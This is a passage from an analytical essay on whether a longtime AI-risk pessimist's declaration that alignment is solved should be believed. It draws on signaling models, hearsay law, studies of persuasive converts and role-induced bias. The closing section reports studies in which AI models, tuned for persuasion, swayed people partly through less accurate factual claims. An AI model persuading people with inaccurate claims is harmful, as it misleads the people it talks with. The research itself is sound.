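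Speakers also want to look honest. Pavesi and Scotti (2017) consider a politician who does not know how well informed an adviser is or whether the adviser favors an interest group. The politician wants good advice now, but also wants to find out whether the adviser is biased before consulting them again. A pessimist who feared appearing to have been bought by a company might keep quiet about a real solution. Like stubbornness, that fear would make pessimists less likely to declare alignment solved, but would not make their declarations less credible.

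### What a pessimist loses and gains

The most personal loss for a pessimist who declared alignment solved would be allies. Longtime pessimists have worked with, written with and often befriended people who share their view. Some of those people would consider the declaration dangerous as well as wrong, because they believe that reassuring governments too early could help to kill everyone.

A reversal could also cost a pessimist their funding. Donors who give to MIRI because they expect disaster would have little reason to continue if its leaders said the danger had passed. A university researcher with a permanent post would lose much less. A pessimist's reputation for foresight is also at risk.

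However, a convert would also benefit. A famous pessimist who declared alignment solved would get much more attention than one who repeated old warnings, with interviews, invitations and probably a book contract. Many people would praise the convert's open-mindedness, including some who had never taken the warnings seriously. Developers would welcome a respected critic's assurance that their products were safe, and could offer access, consulting work or a job.

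The losses come mostly from old allies, and the gains from the press, the public and the industry. A pessimist who cares most about the opinion of fellow researchers has a lot to lose, but one who has already quarreled with them may have little left to lose. The balance also depends on timing, because the first prominent convert would get most of the attention but would lose allies alone, while later converts would get less attention and have others for company.

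A small model shows how these gains weaken the signal. Let *q* be the pessimist's own probability that alignment is solved. If they announce that it is, they gain *V* in the long run if events prove them right and lose *R* if events prove them wrong. They also pay an immediate net cost *C*, which is the immediate losses minus the immediate gains. The announcement is worth making if *qV* − (1 − *q*)*R* − *C* is above zero, or equivalently if:

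*q* > (*R* + *C*) / (*V* + *R*)

Suppose that *V* and *R* are both 10 and the immediate losses are 9, in whatever units the pessimist measures standing and income. The probability at which an announcement becomes worthwhile then depends on the immediate gains:

| Immediate gains | Net cost *C* | Probability above which the pessimist announces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 90% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 17 | −8 | 10% |
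| 19 | −10 | 0% |

In the first row, a listener can infer from the announcement that the pessimist is at least 90% sure. In the second, where immediate gains and losses balance, the pessimist will announce a solution whenever they think it more likely than not. A listener who considered only the old losses and ignored the new gains would badly overestimate the pessimist's confidence. Once the immediate gains exceed the immediate losses by as much as the pessimist would lose by being proved wrong, as in the last row, the pessimist would announce a solution whatever the evidence, so a listener would learn nothing from the announcement.

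The statement is therefore credible largely because the speaker fears being proved wrong, and with alignment that fear may be weak. Years could pass before anyone built a system capable enough to test the verdict, and the speaker could defend a vague verdict despite many failures. If the verdict were wrong and led to human extinction, nobody would be left to blame the speaker. Suppose the pessimist counts *R* as only 2 for these reasons. With gains and losses in balance, they would make the announcement at any probability above 17%.

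However, a researcher who would be ashamed to mislead people would feel bad about giving a false verdict even if nobody found out, and may resist very large rewards for giving one. But a listener who relies on the researcher's conscience is no longer relying on what the researcher loses by changing position, and would have the same reason to trust an equally conscientious optimist.

A pessimist can also get many of the benefits of declaring alignment solved while risking less of their old allies' support. Saying "I am much less worried than I was" attracts attention and a welcome from industry, but lets those allies think the speaker is still on their side. What the speaker stands to lose adds the most credibility to a verdict when it is stated in terms that former allies cannot excuse.

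### How courts treat statements against interest

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3), as amended in December 2024, makes an exception for statements against interest by people who are unavailable to testify. The statement must be one that a reasonable person would have made only if they believed it, because it was so contrary to their financial or property interests, so damaging to their own legal claim, or so likely to expose them to civil or criminal liability.

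The rule tests whether the speaker *believed* the statement. Hearsay can mislead a court because the speaker lied, misperceived something or misremembered it. The harm a speaker risks by making a statement is a safeguard mainly against lying. A researcher whose views have drifted over several years at a developer could fully meet the rule's test of sincerity and still be wrong about alignment.

In a criminal case, if a statement exposes the speaker to prosecution, the rule requires corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate its trustworthiness, no matter how much the speaker stands to lose by it. The 2024 amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* also requires courts to consider independent evidence for and against the statement. For a third party's confession, the committee note lists timing, spontaneity and the speaker's likely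 motives as further factors to consider.

Judges used to be even stricter. The California Law Revision Commission's *Conforming the Evidence Code to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2005), a staff memorandum, describes the 1913 case of *Donnelly v. United States*. Donnelly was on trial for a murder that another man, Joe Dick, had confessed to before dying. Tracks also led from the crime scene to the place where Dick had been staying. The trial court excluded the confession, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected that no statement is so much against interest as a confession of murder. Courts at the time accepted statements against people's financial interests but feared that defendants would invent confessions by others. The modern requirement of corroboration is a compromise between Holmes's view and that fear.

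A pessimist who declared alignment solved would mostly risk losing standing, which the federal rule does not count. California's rule does count it. Section 1230 of the state's Evidence Code, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1230*, covers statements that risk making the speaker "an object of hatred, ridicule, or social disgrace in the community". It also requires the speaker to have "sufficient knowledge of the subject". The Supreme Court had recommended similar language about disgrace for the federal rule, but the House Judiciary Committee deleted it because the committee doubted that such statements were reliable.

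The California Law Revision Commission's staff defended the state's broader rule, citing several eminent scholars of evidence. Their examples of socially damaging statements include admitting adultery and, from an older study, a man's admission that he had fathered a child outside marriage. They also quote law professor Edward Imwinkelried's rule of thumb that an admission counts if it would be defamatory coming from someone else. Saying that a researcher had spent twenty years frightening people over nothing might meet that test, but saying only that they had changed their mind about AI would hardly do so. An ordinary change of scientific opinion, even an awkward one, therefore seems to fall outside California's rule.

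The memorandum also quotes the law professor Miguel Méndez's remark that the assumption behind the doctrine "has not been tested empirically". The staff considered the assumption consistent with psychological research showing that people often lie to protect their own interests, but this research supports it only indirectly. Courts have used the rule for a long time, but that doesn't establish how often statements against the speaker's interest are true.

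### Which words are against interest

A statement can contain both an admission that hurts the speaker and a claim that helps him. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Williamson v. United States* (1994) concerned such a statement. Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the trunk of Reginald Harris's rental car. Harris admitted transporting it but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. He first told an agent that a Cuban man had supplied the drugs and that he was to leave them in a dumpster. When the agent prepared to stage the delivery, Harris withdrew that story and said Williamson had been driving ahead of him in another car. Harris later refused to testify, and the trial court let the agent repeat his statements to the jury, which convicted Williamson.

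The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that are self-incriminating. A confession does not make the rest of the speaker's story more credible, because mixing in some damaging truth is a good way to lie. Harris gave up his only possible defense when he admitted that he knew about the cocaine, but accusing Williamson did him little harm and might have earned him a shorter sentence. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to examine the statements one by one.

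"I was wrong, and alignment is solved" can be split the same way. "I was wrong" is against the speaker's interest because it damages a reputation for foresight. "Alignment is solved" is a claim about the world, and the embarrassment of admitting error does not make it more credible. It also does not follow from the admission, because a pessimist could have been wrong about how AI would develop, or about one argument for disaster, while alignment remained unsolved.

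A real announcement would probably include more than an apology. The pessimist might add that a particular company's method had solved the problem, that governments should relax their rules, and that other pessimists were being unreasonable. If the pessimist worked for that company, these claims would serve their interests, and listeners should not find them more believable because the opening apology was candid.

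The Court also pointed out that even a neutral remark can be against interest in context, so splitting the sentence by its grammar would be too crude. "Sam and I went to Joe's house" sounds harmless, but it is against the speaker's interest if it links them to Sam and Joe's conspiracy. "Alignment is solved" would likewise be strongly against the interest of the head of MIRI, even without an apology, because it would remove the main reason for the organization's campaign. An employee of an AI developer might profit financially from the same statement. Whether the claim itself is against interest therefore depends on the speaker's position when they make it.

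Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by three other justices, would have excluded everything that Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs, so a denial had little chance of working. In her view, his admissions added little to the evidence against him, and he was trying hard to shift the blame. A pessimist could also lose little by admitting that a forecast was wrong if it had already failed in public, and might even win back some respect. The admission is more informative if the speaker could still have defended the old position without looking foolish.

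The hearsay exception for statements against interest applies when the speaker cannot come to court. A living pessimist can usually answer questions, so others do not have to rely only on the fact that the announcement went against the pessimist's interests. They can ask which result changed the pessimist's mind, when that happened, what would change it back, and who was paying the pessimist at the time.

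## Studies of how audiences respond to people who speak against their own side

Since the 1960s, psychologists and political scientists have tested whether people give extra credence to speakers who argue against their own interest or side. People usually do, but the reasons are less clear, and the experiments don't settle whether such speakers deserve the extra credence.

### Early experiments on unexpected speakers

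In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams studied speakers with little prestige. One was a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement, and according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, people found him very persuasive. A criminal has an obvious motive to want weaker policing, so listeners could not attribute his opinion to self-interest.

A later experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, described in Wood's *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), tested this reasoning more closely. Participants read about a small Western town whose main company could either overhaul its waste disposal, at some financial risk, or change it gradually and risk permanently polluting the river. The description left them neutral. They then read a speech in favor of the overhaul by a lawyer running for mayor. Some participants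 learned that he had past ties to industry, and others that he had ties to environmentalists. His audience was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

The lawyer was less persuasive when participants could attribute what he said to his background or his audience. If he had a history with environmentalists, they thought him sincere but suspected that his view of the facts was slanted, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If he was telling a friendly audience what it wanted to hear, they doubted that he meant it, which the researchers called a reporting bias. When neither explanation fit, participants tended to conclude that he held his position because of the facts.

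Both biases could affect a former pessimist. Belief drift is a knowledge bias, and a salary from a developer can cause a reporting bias. Eagly and her colleagues told participants about the lawyer's past and his audience, but people listening to a former pessimist may know the old warnings and not the private reasons for the reversal. Those listeners may wrongly conclude that the facts caused it.

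Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) wrote that research had "consistently" found unexpected speakers more trustworthy and their messages more valid. Wood was more cautious in an earlier review, noting that several studies failed to find the predicted effects. In a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who took the expected position lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom people had no expectations. Wood also predicted that people who strongly disagreed with a message would think it biased however surprising the speaker was. Someone convinced that superintelligence will be lethal might likewise look for a hidden motive before accepting a former pessimist's evidence.

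None of these speakers had publicly changed his mind. Levine and Valle (1975), in *The convert as a credible communicator*, compared a former alcoholic with a lifelong teetotaler, each arguing against alcohol. Across four versions, the former alcoholic spoke either in the first person or impersonally, and had once drunk either about as much as the participant now did or far more. Participants rated all four versions more favorably than the teetotaler, even when the wording was identical. They preferred the versions in which he spoke in the first person and those in which he had once drunk heavily.

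If the same preference applied to opinions, a pessimist who once put the chance of disaster at 99.5% would be a more impressive convert than one who said 60%. But a former alcoholic also knows from experience what drinking does, so participants may have been responding to that knowledge rather than to his change of heart. The study measured how persuasive people thought the message was, which is different from whether it changed their opinions or their drinking.

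### Mark Lynas on modified crops

The environmentalist Mark Lynas helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops before he came out in favor of them. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell et al., 2019) used video of his 2013 speech to test why conversions persuade. In the spring of 2017, the researchers showed 727 American adults one of three excerpts, assigned at random.

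In the advocacy version, Lynas made four claims: GM crops need less insecticide, they bring billions of dollars in benefits to farmers in developing countries, farmers want them enough to pirate them, and the technology is safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In the short conversion, he listed his old beliefs on the same four points, called them myths, and gave his current views. The long conversion added that he began reading the research after realizing that his movement was rejecting science on crops while he defended science on climate change.

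| | Advocacy | Short conversion | Long conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (minutes:seconds) | 1:30 | 1:23 | 3:15 |
| Viewers who thought he had changed his mind | 54% | 92% | 91% |
| Lynas's credibility, relative to advocacy (7-point scale) | – | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Strength of his arguments, relative to advocacy (7-point scale) | – | +0.28 | +0.28 |

The small differences in credibility could easily be due to chance, but both conversions clearly made the arguments seem stronger. Viewers who found the arguments stronger also had more favorable attitudes to GM crops. The researchers estimated that the conversions improved attitudes by 0.15 through this route, a fifth of a standard deviation, and by about 0.01 through credibility. Lyons and colleagues report no effect through credibility. Their confidence interval for the long conversion, 0.002 to 0.023, just excludes zero, but an effect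 that small would hardly matter. Across all routes in their regression, the short conversion improved attitudes by about 0.08 and the long one by about 0.13, both modest amounts.

The article's subtitle is "Strong Arguments, Not Costly Signals". If that is right, Lynas was more convincing because he raised the usual objections and answered them, not because viewers gave him credit for sacrificing something. Earlier research had found that answering objections works better than presenting only one side. Lyons drew the same lesson in a summary by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where he had been a researcher. An optimist about alignment could use this technique too, by stating the pessimists' best arguments and replying to them.

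But the experiment had no version in which someone who had always supported GM crops rebutted the same four myths, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the rebuttal and how much from Lynas having once believed the myths himself.

The evidence against credibility is also weaker than the subtitle suggests. Of the viewers who saw the advocacy version, 54% thought Lynas had changed his mind, compared with 92% in the other group, perhaps because they had heard of him or because an environmentalist who praises GM crops sounds like a convert. Comparing the two groups would therefore show only about two fifths of any effect that believing in his conversion had on his credibility.

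The finding about argument strength has a further problem. The researchers asked viewers about GM crops first and about the arguments afterwards. Some of the questions about the arguments, such as whether they "helped me feel confident about GM crops", come close to asking about attitudes again. Viewers who had become more favorable to GM crops for some other reason, such as trust in Lynas, might therefore have rated his arguments higher.

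Only 19% of participants called the subject very or extremely important, and 8% said they knew a lot about it. They probably didn't know enough to appreciate what Lynas had lost among environmentalists. People who follow AI safety would know which friends and donors Yudkowsky stood to lose, so those losses might carry more weight with them.

### Vaccine converts

Two later studies tested conversion messages about COVID-19 vaccines, a subject on which many people did have strong feelings. In the first, *Facing the Strain* by Conlin, Baker and Zhang, participants read one of three conversion messages or one of three one-sided advocacy messages, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds conversion messages effective in reaching vaccine-hesitant populations* (2022). Among hesitant participants, the conversion messages improved both attitudes to vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated.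 Among the most hesitant, the improvement in attitudes came through the speaker's credibility, which had made almost no difference in the Lynas experiment. Among the less hesitant, it was related to how much they mentally argued against the message.

*Re-Routing Persuasion*, the second study, by Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, recruited only unvaccinated Americans. Conversion messages again improved attitudes more than advocacy did, but they did not directly reduce resistance to vaccination. This time, how similar participants felt to the speaker explained the effect, rather than the perceived strength of the argument.

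In all three studies, a convert's story persuaded better than one-sided advocacy, but the explanations differed. Participants' involvement in the issue doesn't account for the difference, because the results run opposite to Wood's assumption, following Chaiken, that people rely on impressions of the speaker when an issue matters little to them. Argument strength mattered for GM crops, which few participants cared about, and the speaker's credibility mattered for the people most worried about vaccines. All three studies also compared two-sided conversion stories with one-sided advocacy, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the speaker's conversion from the effect of rebutting the other side.

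### Politicians and newspapers

In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) ran two online experiments, a pilot with 970 people and a larger one with 1,338. Everyone read an article in which a Republican politician questioned climate science. One group read nothing else. The others also read a correction that set out the scientific consensus. Its content was the same for each group, but it was attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

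In The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), Benegal and Scruggs write that Republican and independent participants responded best to corrections from Republicans. The effect on whether they saw climate change as serious was as much as 15 percent larger than when scientists made the same correction. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that such statements carry weight because they are rare and could harm the speaker. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

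Democrats also agreed more with the correction when a Republican made it than when a Democrat did, so the whole explanation cannot be that Republicans trust other Republicans regardless of whether a statement hurts the speaker. Still, effects like these may not be dependable. Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021) had less success with such messages in *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions*.

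Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, ran experiments on election fraud claims in the United States and Brazil. They compared corrections from credible people speaking against their own interest with "prebunking", which warns people about false claims in advance and explains how elections are kept secure. Tech Policy Press' *Bolstering election credibility in the US and Brazil* reports that the corrections made Americans more likely to accept that Joe Biden had won in 2020 and less likely to believe that fraud had been widespread. Prebunking also raised confidence in elections. The two kinds of message differed in content and concerned different elections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speaking against interest.

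All these experiments measured people's reactions soon after showing them a message. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) instead examined real newspaper endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. In its model, each newspaper has private information about the candidates and endorses the Democrat if that information is favorable enough. A left-leaning newspaper requires less favorable information than a right-leaning one, so its endorsement of a Democrat is less informative to readers, much as in Calvert's model of biased advisers.

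Knight and Chiang estimated each paper's leaning from its owner and its readers' preferences before the endorsement. They put the chance that the New York Times would endorse Al Gore in 2000 at 90%, and the chance for the Dallas Morning News at 17%. If a paper endorses the Democrat with probability *P*, their measure of how much a reader should learn from that endorsement is:

*credibility = φ(z) / P*

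Here *z* is the point on the standard normal curve with a share *P* of the area to its right, and *φ(z)* is the height of the curve at that point. The Times's endorsement of Gore scores 0.20. An endorsement of Gore by the Dallas paper, which backed George W. Bush, would have scored 1.49, more than seven times as much.

Knight and Chiang then used daily polls of 32,014 people to compare each paper's readers before and after its endorsement. They estimated that the most surprising endorsements among the 20 largest papers, the Denver Post's for Gore and the Chicago Sun-Times's for Bush, each persuaded about 3% of readers. The predictable endorsements by the Times and the Dallas paper persuaded less than 1%. When they ignored how surprising an endorsement was, they could not distinguish the average effect from zero.

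The result held up in most of their checks, but it weakened when they allowed for a separate trend in each newspaper's readership, and it lost statistical significance when they judged a newspaper's leaning by everyone in its market instead of by its readers. Even at face value, 3% is a small shift. Voters had months of other information about Gore and Bush, and people who already follow the alignment debate may be just as hard to persuade.

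### Persuasive converts who are wrong

These studies measured how audiences respond to converts, not whether converts are right. The experimenters chose the messages and assigned them at random, so the teetotaler and the former alcoholic could make the same claim in the same words, and it was equally true from either. In Benegal and Scruggs's experiments, the Republican politicians were correct only because the researchers had given them the climate scientists' conclusion. They still persuaded people better than the scientists did, though the scientists knew far more about the climate.

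The experiments measure how strong listeners think a convert's testimony is. Its actual strength, expressed as a likelihood ratio, depends on the false-verdict rate, which these experiments don't measure. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to list converts from disputes that have since been settled, including obscure converts who turned out to be wrong, and count how often each kind of verdict was correct.

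A convert who is trusted more than they deserve can do more harm than an unreliable speaker whom nobody believes. In the earlier example, an official will lift restrictions on very capable AI only if the chance that alignment is solved is at least 70%. Across 1,000 such situations, in 100 of which alignment is solved, a pessimist with a 10% chance of being compromised would announce a solution in 37 of those 100 and in 98 of the other 900. After an announcement, an official who knew about the risk of compromise would put the chance that alignment is solved at 27% and keep the restrictions. An official who believed the pessimist was incorruptible would put it at 77% and lift the restrictions all 135 times, 98 of them wrongly.

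The optimist in the same example would announce a solution in 90 of the 100 situations where alignment is solved and in 540 of the 900 where it isn't. That is more than five times as many false announcements as the pessimist would make, but after each one the official would put the chance that alignment is solved at only 14% and leave the restrictions in place.

Anyone who wanted the public to believe that alignment was solved would therefore do better to promote one convert than a dozen optimists. They could pick that convert from everyone who had ever worried about AI. Lyons and colleagues warn that people could deliberately use conversion messages to undermine public understanding of science.

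A study by Hovland and Weiss (1951) suggests that many people could go on believing that alignment was solved long after they had stopped trusting the former pessimist who told them so. The researchers gave people articles on four controversial topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell antihistamines without a prescription, and attributed each article to either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. The untrustworthy sources changed fewer minds at first. A month later that difference had faded, apparently because people remembered the content but no longer connected it with the source. The study did not test what happens when a trusted source loses its reputation later, because participants learned the source along with each article.

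## Experiments on how taking a side or talking to AI changes belief

Belief drift is hard to study in real careers because people choose their jobs partly based on what they already believe. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people to sides at random. If two groups receive the same information and then disagree in the direction of their assigned sides, the assignment caused the disagreement.

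### A motorcycle accident in Texas

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment built around a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a driver. According to Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000. They also said what settlement would look fair to a neutral outsider. Then each participant playing the plaintiff had 30 minutes to reach a settlement with one playing the defendant, and delay cost them both money.

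Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the testimony. The others learned their side only after they had read it, guessed the award and judged what settlement would be fair. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports that learning the side first widened the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses by $25,491, and the gap between their ideas of a fair settlement by $26,031. The award itself was only $30,560. Pairs who learned their sides first failed to settle in 28% of cases, compared with 6% for the other pairs.

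*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment and found broadly similar but smaller effects. The effect on guesses about the award fell from 0.93 standard deviations to 0.39, and the effect on judgements of fairness fell from 1.09 to 0.65.

According to Autor's slides, the design is based on the hypothesis that it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes an earlier version of the experiment, whose results fit this hypothesis. Both sides read the same file, but each remembered more of the arguments in its own favor.

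This seems only partly reassuring about a pessimist who studied alignment for fifteen years and then joined an AI developer. Like the participants who learned their sides late, that person studied the evidence before taking a side. But those participants also made their guesses before learning their sides, so the assignment could not have affected the guesses, and nobody asked them to guess again after bargaining. Their higher settlement rate suggests that their early judgments held up during the bargaining, which lasted only half an hour.

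A more serious difficulty is that a verdict that alignment is solved would depend on new evidence, and the pessimist's earlier reading covers only the old arguments for disaster. The pessimist would already have been assigned a side when reading the results that supposedly solved the problem, perhaps from their own employer.

*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020) reports on 391 students who took part in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading, across six semesters of a business law course. Each group had a lawyer for the government, a lawyer for the defendant and a justice. Afterwards, the students predicted who would win. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted a government win, compared with fewer than 20% of the defendant's lawyers. The justices were in between.

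In five of those semesters, students read and discussed the basic law of insider trading before they learned their side, then had at most 40 minutes with the case itself. Their predictions were further apart than in the remaining semester, when students learned their side five days ahead, before reading any of the law. Spamann did not assign the timing at random, and the early group also read a much longer extract from the court's opinion, so the comparison is weak evidence about timing. Still, studying the subject neutrally first did not stop students from taking a partisan view of a new case. A pessimist's years of independent study might not prevent this either.

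### Debaters who believe what they argue

Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether the effect survives among people with more at stake and more practice than students in a classroom. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where organizers randomly assign each team a side and the team has 15 minutes to prepare. One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters on that motion estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free travel zone. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

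After those 15 minutes, debaters thought factual claims were more likely to be true if they favored their own side, with a gap of 7.2 percentage points between the two sides. They were also more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win, by 5.9 points. Belief in their own talent cannot explain this second gap, because their own debate did not count. A third measure, how they divided money between charities, showed no clear effect before the debate and a small one after it.

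Hearing the other side for an hour did not bring the debaters' views together. The gap on facts was still 5.1 points after the debate. At the online tournaments, which measured confidence before and after the debate, the gap in confidence went from 6.9 points to 7.9. The debaters had been listening, since they could name more arguments for their opponents' side than before. About 80% of the post-debate gap on facts remained the next day.

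Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 euros to 50 made no clear difference. Experience helped only on questions of fact. Debaters with more than the median years of debating had a gap of about 4 points on these, compared with 10 for the rest, but were just as biased about which side would win. Predicting the winner is closer to what a pessimist has to do, since it calls for an overall judgment of which case is stronger.

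These effects are modest, averaging about a fifth of those in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that topic choice and journals' preference for striking results inflated the laboratory figures. If each side contributed half of the 7-point gap, arguing a position moved a debater by about 3.5 points. A pessimist who raised their estimate of the chance that alignment was solved from 10% to 13.5% would hardly declare alignment solved.

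But a job lasts longer than a debate, so it could shift belief repeatedly. A move from 50% to 53.5% multiplies the odds by 1.15. Twenty such shifts in a row, if none faded, would multiply the odds by 16.5 and take the pessimist from 10% to 65%. None of these experiments tested whether such shifts add up, and they may well level off after the first few. The debaters also knew that their side had been drawn at random and that they might argue the opposite in the next round, whereas an employee has chosen a side and has no such reminder.

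The same experiments cast doubt on the pessimists' original beliefs. Someone paid to warn the public about AI has also taken or been assigned a side and spent years collecting arguments for it. Some of the confidence behind a very high p(doom) may come from that role. The earlier contrast between the head of MIRI and a developer's employee therefore applies to how their roles shape their beliefs, as well as to what they stand to gain.

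### Whether the belief is real

An employee might say what suits the employer but privately think otherwise. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested for this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They gave participants the same information about a company for sale and had some act as auditors for the buyer or the seller. The auditors valued the company publicly for their clients, and then privately, with a reward for matching the assessment of impartial experts. Their private valuations also favored their clients, so they apparently believed their own biased figures.

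In *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2013), participants acted as prosecutor or defense counsel in a criminal case and, after the role had ended, predicted the court's ruling. Their predictions still favored the side they had represented, even though, as Stark and Milyavsky report, accurate predictions could earn 100 euros. Spamann notes that participants no longer had any motive to favor their side by then, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation. Engel and Glöckner think that people adjust their view of each piece of evidence until all of it fits one consistent story, and that they keep believing the story after they no longer have a reason to tell it.

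Two common tests of a convert's independence therefore seem weaker than people assume. If a researcher at an AI developer offers to bet money that alignment is solved, the offer shows only that they believe it. A researcher who resigns and sells their shares before giving the verdict no longer has the incentive, but may still interpret the evidence the way they learned to on the job.

### Arguing against oneself

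People who know about this bias do not seem to escape it. The judges at the online debates, who were experienced members of the debating community, expected the bias and predicted a gap on facts of 10.5 points; the real gap was 7.8. Spamann reminded half of the students in two semesters that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, and detected no effect. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes earlier research in which participants who learned about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think themselves immune.

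In *Creating Convergence*, researchers ran the motorcycle case with 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. Listing weaknesses reduced the average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%.

Later results were weaker. Stark and Milyavsky gave 468 law students a similar file and task. The task reduced the bias in their predictions of the award but not in their views of what was fair. They also cite a study of practicing lawyers with real cases, in which listing weaknesses did not reduce the bias. The researchers in that study suggested that people more invested in the outcome are harder to correct. An employee with a career and shares at stake resembles those lawyers more than the business students.

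Stark and Milyavsky also found that the bias was stronger in students with a high "need for closure", a preference for a definite answer over ambiguity. A listener could look for signs of this in a convert's earlier writing. Someone who went from near-certainty of doom to near-certainty of safety, with little time in between, would be less reliable than someone who has been comfortable saying "I don't know" for years.

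A convert could take precautions against their views drifting, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did when he went to work for Anthropic. They could at least publish the best case against their own verdict and explain what they make of it. This would give outsiders something to check, even if writing it didn't correct the convert's own errors.

The effect of taking a side also depends on the type of evidence. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* describes a bargaining experiment in which opponents received the same information. Their expectations converged when the information had only one obvious interpretation but moved further apart when it had several. Much of the evidence about alignment is open to several interpretations. For example, when a model behaves well in an audit that it may have recognized as one, a researcher's side could easily determine how they interpret the result. A verdict based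 on a result that critics and developers interpret the same way would be much less susceptible to this effect.

### The pull of a public record

In nearly all of these experiments, people took a side on a question they had not previously argued about. Longtime pessimists have already argued their side in public, which should make their beliefs harder to change.

*Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018) found in experiments that people who had committed to an opinion gave less weight to valuable information that came afterwards. If the same is true of pessimists, only strong evidence would change their minds, even if they weren't worried about their reputations.

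The finding that commitment makes people resist information is probably the best experimental support for giving a pessimist's reversal special weight. But beliefs may also drift through new colleagues, new habits of speech and a new sense of which questions are worth asking, and a committed person wouldn't think to resist these because they don't look like arguments. Whether commitment makes the pessimist's verdict stronger evidence depends on whether it blocks drift more than it blocks information.

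The earlier odds calculation, with a listener who starts at 10% and a pessimist who has a 10% chance of being compromised, can show how much this matters. Suppose now that the compromise is drift, and that commitment halves the pessimist's response to evidence, to drift, or to both:

| What commitment halves | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4 | 27% |
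| Response to drift only | 5.6 | 38% |
| Response to both | 3.5 | 28% |
| Response to evidence only | 2.2 | 20% |

(Halving the response to evidence halves the chance of an honest announcement, whether true or false.) In the last row, the pessimist's stubbornness makes the verdict less credible because it filters out good reasons for changing sides and leaves the bad ones. Stubbornness didn't reduce credibility in the earlier case, where pride blocked every kind of announcement equally. Falk and Zimmermann's experiments don't show which row describes a real researcher, because they didn't compare the effect of commitment with that of years in changed surroundings.

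The record of how a pessimist changed their mind is therefore informative. Someone whose public statements stayed the same until a particular result appeared, and who then explained why it met their old objections, was probably persuaded by evidence. A slow softening over three years at a new employer, with no result to point to, is what drift would produce, but many small pieces of good evidence could produce it too. A gradual convert therefore needs to say what that evidence was.

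### Persuasion by AI models

Researchers now spend much of their working day with AI models, and the models might change their views about AI. David Dalrymple's conversations with models are one reason to take this possibility seriously. The experiments on it have mostly tested members of the public, on topics other than AI.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction remained two months later. Belief barely changed in a control group that talked to the model about something unrelated.

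A professional fact-checker rated over 99% of a sample of the model's claims true. The participants had mostly heard good evidence and responded to it, as anyone would hope a pessimist might, so their change of belief was not drift in the sense that matters here. The study shows that people can be argued out of firm, identity-laden beliefs, but it does not show that a model can persuade people of something false.

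The later work is more worrying on that point. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, across 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims. But the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so people were partly persuaded by false claims. About 40% of the effect remained after a month.

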